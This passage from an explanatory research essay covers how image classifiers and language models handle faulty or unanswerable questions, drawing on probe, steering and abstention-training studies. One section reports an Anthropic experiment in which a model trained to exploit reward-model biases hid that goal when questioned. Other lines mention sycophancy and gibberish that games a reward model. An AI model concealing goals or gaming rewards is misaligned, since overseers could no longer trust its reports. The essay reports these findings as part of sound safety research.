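| Ordinary outlier exposure | 96.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Reject class, with altered outliers in training (ATOM) | 96.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Both kinds of alteration in training (HALO) | 91.1% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 61.8% |

Ordinary outlier exposure gave no protection. Training on altered outliers (the middle row) clearly moved the fault, since it helped against altered outliers but hardly at all against altered familiar images. HALO's training includes both, and it penalizes the classifier if a tiny change to any image changes its output much. This recovered a good deal of the lost performance but lowered performance on unaltered images by about five and a half points. When both kinds of image were altered, however, HALO's average was still only about 12 points above chance,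 and it was slightly below chance on outliers from CIFAR-100, which most resemble the familiar photographs.

### Answering questions that a model can reject

Language models may be easier to repair than image classifiers, because many can already identify a faulty question if asked whether it is faulty. But they often answer such questions anyway.

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) presents FaultyScience, a collection of over 15,000 faulty questions from about 100 students. In one, a stack of card decks starts with 543 clubs, Jake has taken 561 of them, and he puts 111 back. GPT-4 calculated that 93 were left. When asked whether the question had a problem, it pointed out that Jake had taken more clubs than the stack contained.

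The researchers asked four models 1,000 of these questions in three ways: with a plain request to answer, with a hint to say so if something prevented an answer, and with a direct question about whether there was an issue. The table shows how often each model identified the fault.

| Model | Plain request | With a hint | Asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
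| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The last column probably overstates what the models can recognize. As in BullshitBench, every question was faulty, so a model that objected to everything would have earned a perfect score, and asking whether there is an issue makes a yes more likely. The hint is better evidence, because one sentence with no information about the particular question nearly quadrupled Qwen's rate. The model must have had some ability it wasn't using.

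The human labels are also less reliable than the size of the collection suggests. Two annotators judged each question, and they agreed on only about 27% of them, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, so they must have been applying different standards. Testing only on questions that both called faulty helps, but most of the training questions were called faulty by only one.

When Ahn and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with its answers, they found that in about 35% of the mismatches it had done the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In another 25%, it had answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest.

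### Stopping a model that has found the flaw

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought, so researchers can inspect the steps before an answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five such models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to write "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The weakest model did so 16.9% of the time. It invented an answer to 27.8% of the problems and reached the length limit without answering the other 55.3%. The paper's title, which refers to answering, therefore describes only a minority of this model's failures.

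The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of space, the models abstained correctly when interrupted at some point. They could often explain the flaw too, although the request for an explanation already revealed that the problem was unanswerable.

As a less leading test, Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and passed 80% by the end for most of the models. Late in the reasoning, though, the probe may be detecting little more than the text itself, since a model that has just written that a value is missing will have activations that reflect those words.

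The probe was still useful without any change to the model's weights. Whenever it classified a problem as unsolvable, a program inserted a strict reminder not to guess and let the model finish early.

| Model | Unsolvable problems declined | Solvable problems answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
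| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Without the reminder that declining was acceptable, early stopping made the models invent more answers than they had originally. A well-timed reminder was enough to make them use an ability they already had.

### A signal that precedes the answer

Du and Hu looked for such a signal before a model writes anything, which rules out the possibility that a probe is reading the model's own remarks. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026), they paired solvable problems with ones that break a formal rule, such as computing the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They recorded each model's internal state after it had read a problem, then removed the 100 directions along which solvable problems vary most, since these mainly reflect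 topic and format. If $\mu_U$ and $\mu_A$ are the average remaining states for impossible and answerable problems, the direction that separates them is

$$d = \frac{\mu_U - \mu_A}{\lVert \mu_U - \mu_A \rVert}$$

A new problem's position along this single direction distinguished impossible problems from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 93.9% across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Neither length nor difficulty explained the result. The direction separated the mathematics problems about equally well in models trained only to predict text, so the signal comes from the initial training.

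Du and Hu then asked why models answer anyway. Earlier work had found a direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. The cosine between that direction and the one for impossibility averaged only 0.087, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Du and Hu see this as a routing failure, in which the signal exists but doesn't reach the mechanism for refusing.

The low cosine supports that idea less than it seems to. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and there is no obvious reason why a model should represent an impossible cotangent like a request for a weapon. The best reply to the cotangent problem also isn't the kind of refusal that a weapon request calls for. A more relevant comparison used only impossible problems and found the direction separating those where the model flagged the fault from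 those where it answered. The cosine between that direction and the impossibility signal was about 0.40, so the signal and the behavior are loosely connected.

Changing the signal also changed how some models behaved. Adding it while Mistral 7B worked on valid problems made the model treat about a third more of them as invalid than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it made the model answer many impossible problems it had previously challenged. On programming problems, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 14B responded about as strongly as Mistral, while Qwen3 8B responded less. On mathematics problems, only subtracting the signal worked well in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, and neither change worked reliably in Qwen3 14B. Large changes sometimes made a model's output incoherent. Just adding the signal would be a poor repair because it also makes a model reject valid problems.

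These results all concern problems that break formal rules. The same kind of steering had little effect on questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. An invented measure such as "fiduciary intensity" breaks no rule of mathematics or programming, so these results don't show whether models have a usable signal for it.

### Familiar names

Research on factual questions suggests why nonsense built from real terms might be especially hard to reject. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represent recognizable concepts. By default, some of these features lead the model to say that it doesn't have enough information. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress this default, but the unknown name Michael Batkin doesn't, so the model declines to answer.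 When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features themselves, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference if the model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The model also recognizes "fiduciary" and "board resolution", so a question that combines real terms into nonsense might suppress the default in the same way. Extending the finding to nonsense questions is a guess, and the model is old. Anthropic also says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

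### Connecting the signal to behavior

If a model already has a signal for faulty questions, abstention training could work by connecting that signal to the reply, which would repair the fault rather than hide it. This would also be easier than outlier exposure in a small image classifier, which may have no suitable signal. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs from its internal features. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so it had no signal for training to connect to its output.

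The best evidence that training removes the fault comes from Ahn and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 72B on its own replies. They used two examples for each training question, one with an "answer" marker followed by the model's usual answer, and one with a "diagnose" marker followed by its own judgment of the question. After training, the model identified faults in questions 67.8% of the time under a plain request, up from 10.8%. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard but valid science questions, hardly changed (34.2% before, 33.9% after). Because the judgments came from the model itself, the training must have worked largely by making it use an ability it already had.

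However, the training gave the model little guidance about when to diagnose. All the questions came from the faulty collection, and each one appeared with both markers. "Diagnose" had a weight of 1 and "answer" a weight of 0.6, so if $p$ is the probability of choosing "diagnose", the loss on the marker is

$$-\ln p - 0.6\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = 1/1.6$, or 62.5%, whether or not a question is sound. A second version, trained on GPT-4's replies, shows that the marker was only loosely tied to what followed. BBH here is a set of valid questions about causes.

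| Test | Replies that began with "diagnose" | Share of these that gave a diagnosis | Replies that began with "answer" but gave a diagnosis, as a share of all "answer" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaultyScience | 54% | 96% | 55% |
| BBH | 32% | 17% | 11% |
| GPQA | 20% | 0% | 0% |

On GPQA, a fifth of the replies contained the marker for a diagnosis, but no reply gave one. This was better for users, because the questions were valid. But the marker was supposed to show what the model had decided, and anyone who trusted it would often be misled. The text of the replies depended much more on the question than on the marker.

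The remaining errors also show how weak the connection can be. Given −2 moles of magnesium or a gear that weighs −2 kg, the trained model tended to ignore the minus sign and answer as if the question were sound. Not every listed error is a fault, though. Asked how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water would fill in ten years, the model said it was assuming a pool of 200,000 liters and calculated 0.91, which most people would find more helpful than a refusal.

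None of these three studies examines a model's internals both before and after abstention training, though Du and Hu's method would allow it. If training strengthened the connection between signal and behavior, the cosine between them should rise from 0.40, and steering along the signal should affect refusals more. If training instead built a separate detector for the kinds of question it used, neither would change much, and the model would probably miss other kinds of faulty question that it could identify when asked.

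### Finding a fault that training has concealed

Anthropic has run something close to the planted-fault test, though the fault did not involve nonsense. Its researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of scoring well with the reward models used in training by exploiting their known biases. The training also penalized the model for mentioning those biases. When asked directly, the model tended not to reveal the goal, but its internal features showed it.

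This is encouraging because inspecting the model's internals succeeded where questioning failed. But the case was favorable, since the researchers knew what they had planted. A developer who trains away a confident answer to a lone ruler may not know that rulers matter at all. Liu and colleagues' method has an advantage here because it leaves the model's weights alone, so anyone who switches the monitor off can still see the original fault.

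### When a reliable refusal is enough

For many deployed systems, a reliable refusal is useful even if the model refuses for a shallow reason. Someone who photographs their thumb by mistake benefits when a plant-disease app reports that no leaf is visible, whether the app recognizes leaves or only the kinds of picture people take by accident. The developer needs to know that users' mistakes resemble those in the test and that the app rarely rejects real leaves.

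This defense fails once someone is searching for exceptions. Suppose a system refuses 95% of the nonsense it receives. For a user who sends one faulty question by accident, that is a large improvement. A person who can try 50 unrelated variations will get at least one past it with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Training one model against another's scores runs this search automatically and at a far larger scale, which is how optimized gibberish got high scores from a reward model that rejected random tokens.

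The refusal also doesn't prevent the harm that the bad cue causes on valid inputs. The skin-cancer classifier gives a spot with $\ell = 1$ a probability of 0.95 with a ruler beside it and 0.73 without one. If the clinic follows up only on spots above 0.8, it will miss this patient when the doctor didn't use a ruler, no matter how uncertain the classifier has become about rulers on tables. Developers therefore have to measure the fault itself as well as the behavior they trained. Consistency training, for instance, made models that were already sycophantic more sycophantic.

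Developers can easily keep a copy of the model from before the training for comparison. If the two versions respond differently to nonsense but make the same mistakes on unusual valid inputs, the training has probably changed only how the model handles nonsense.
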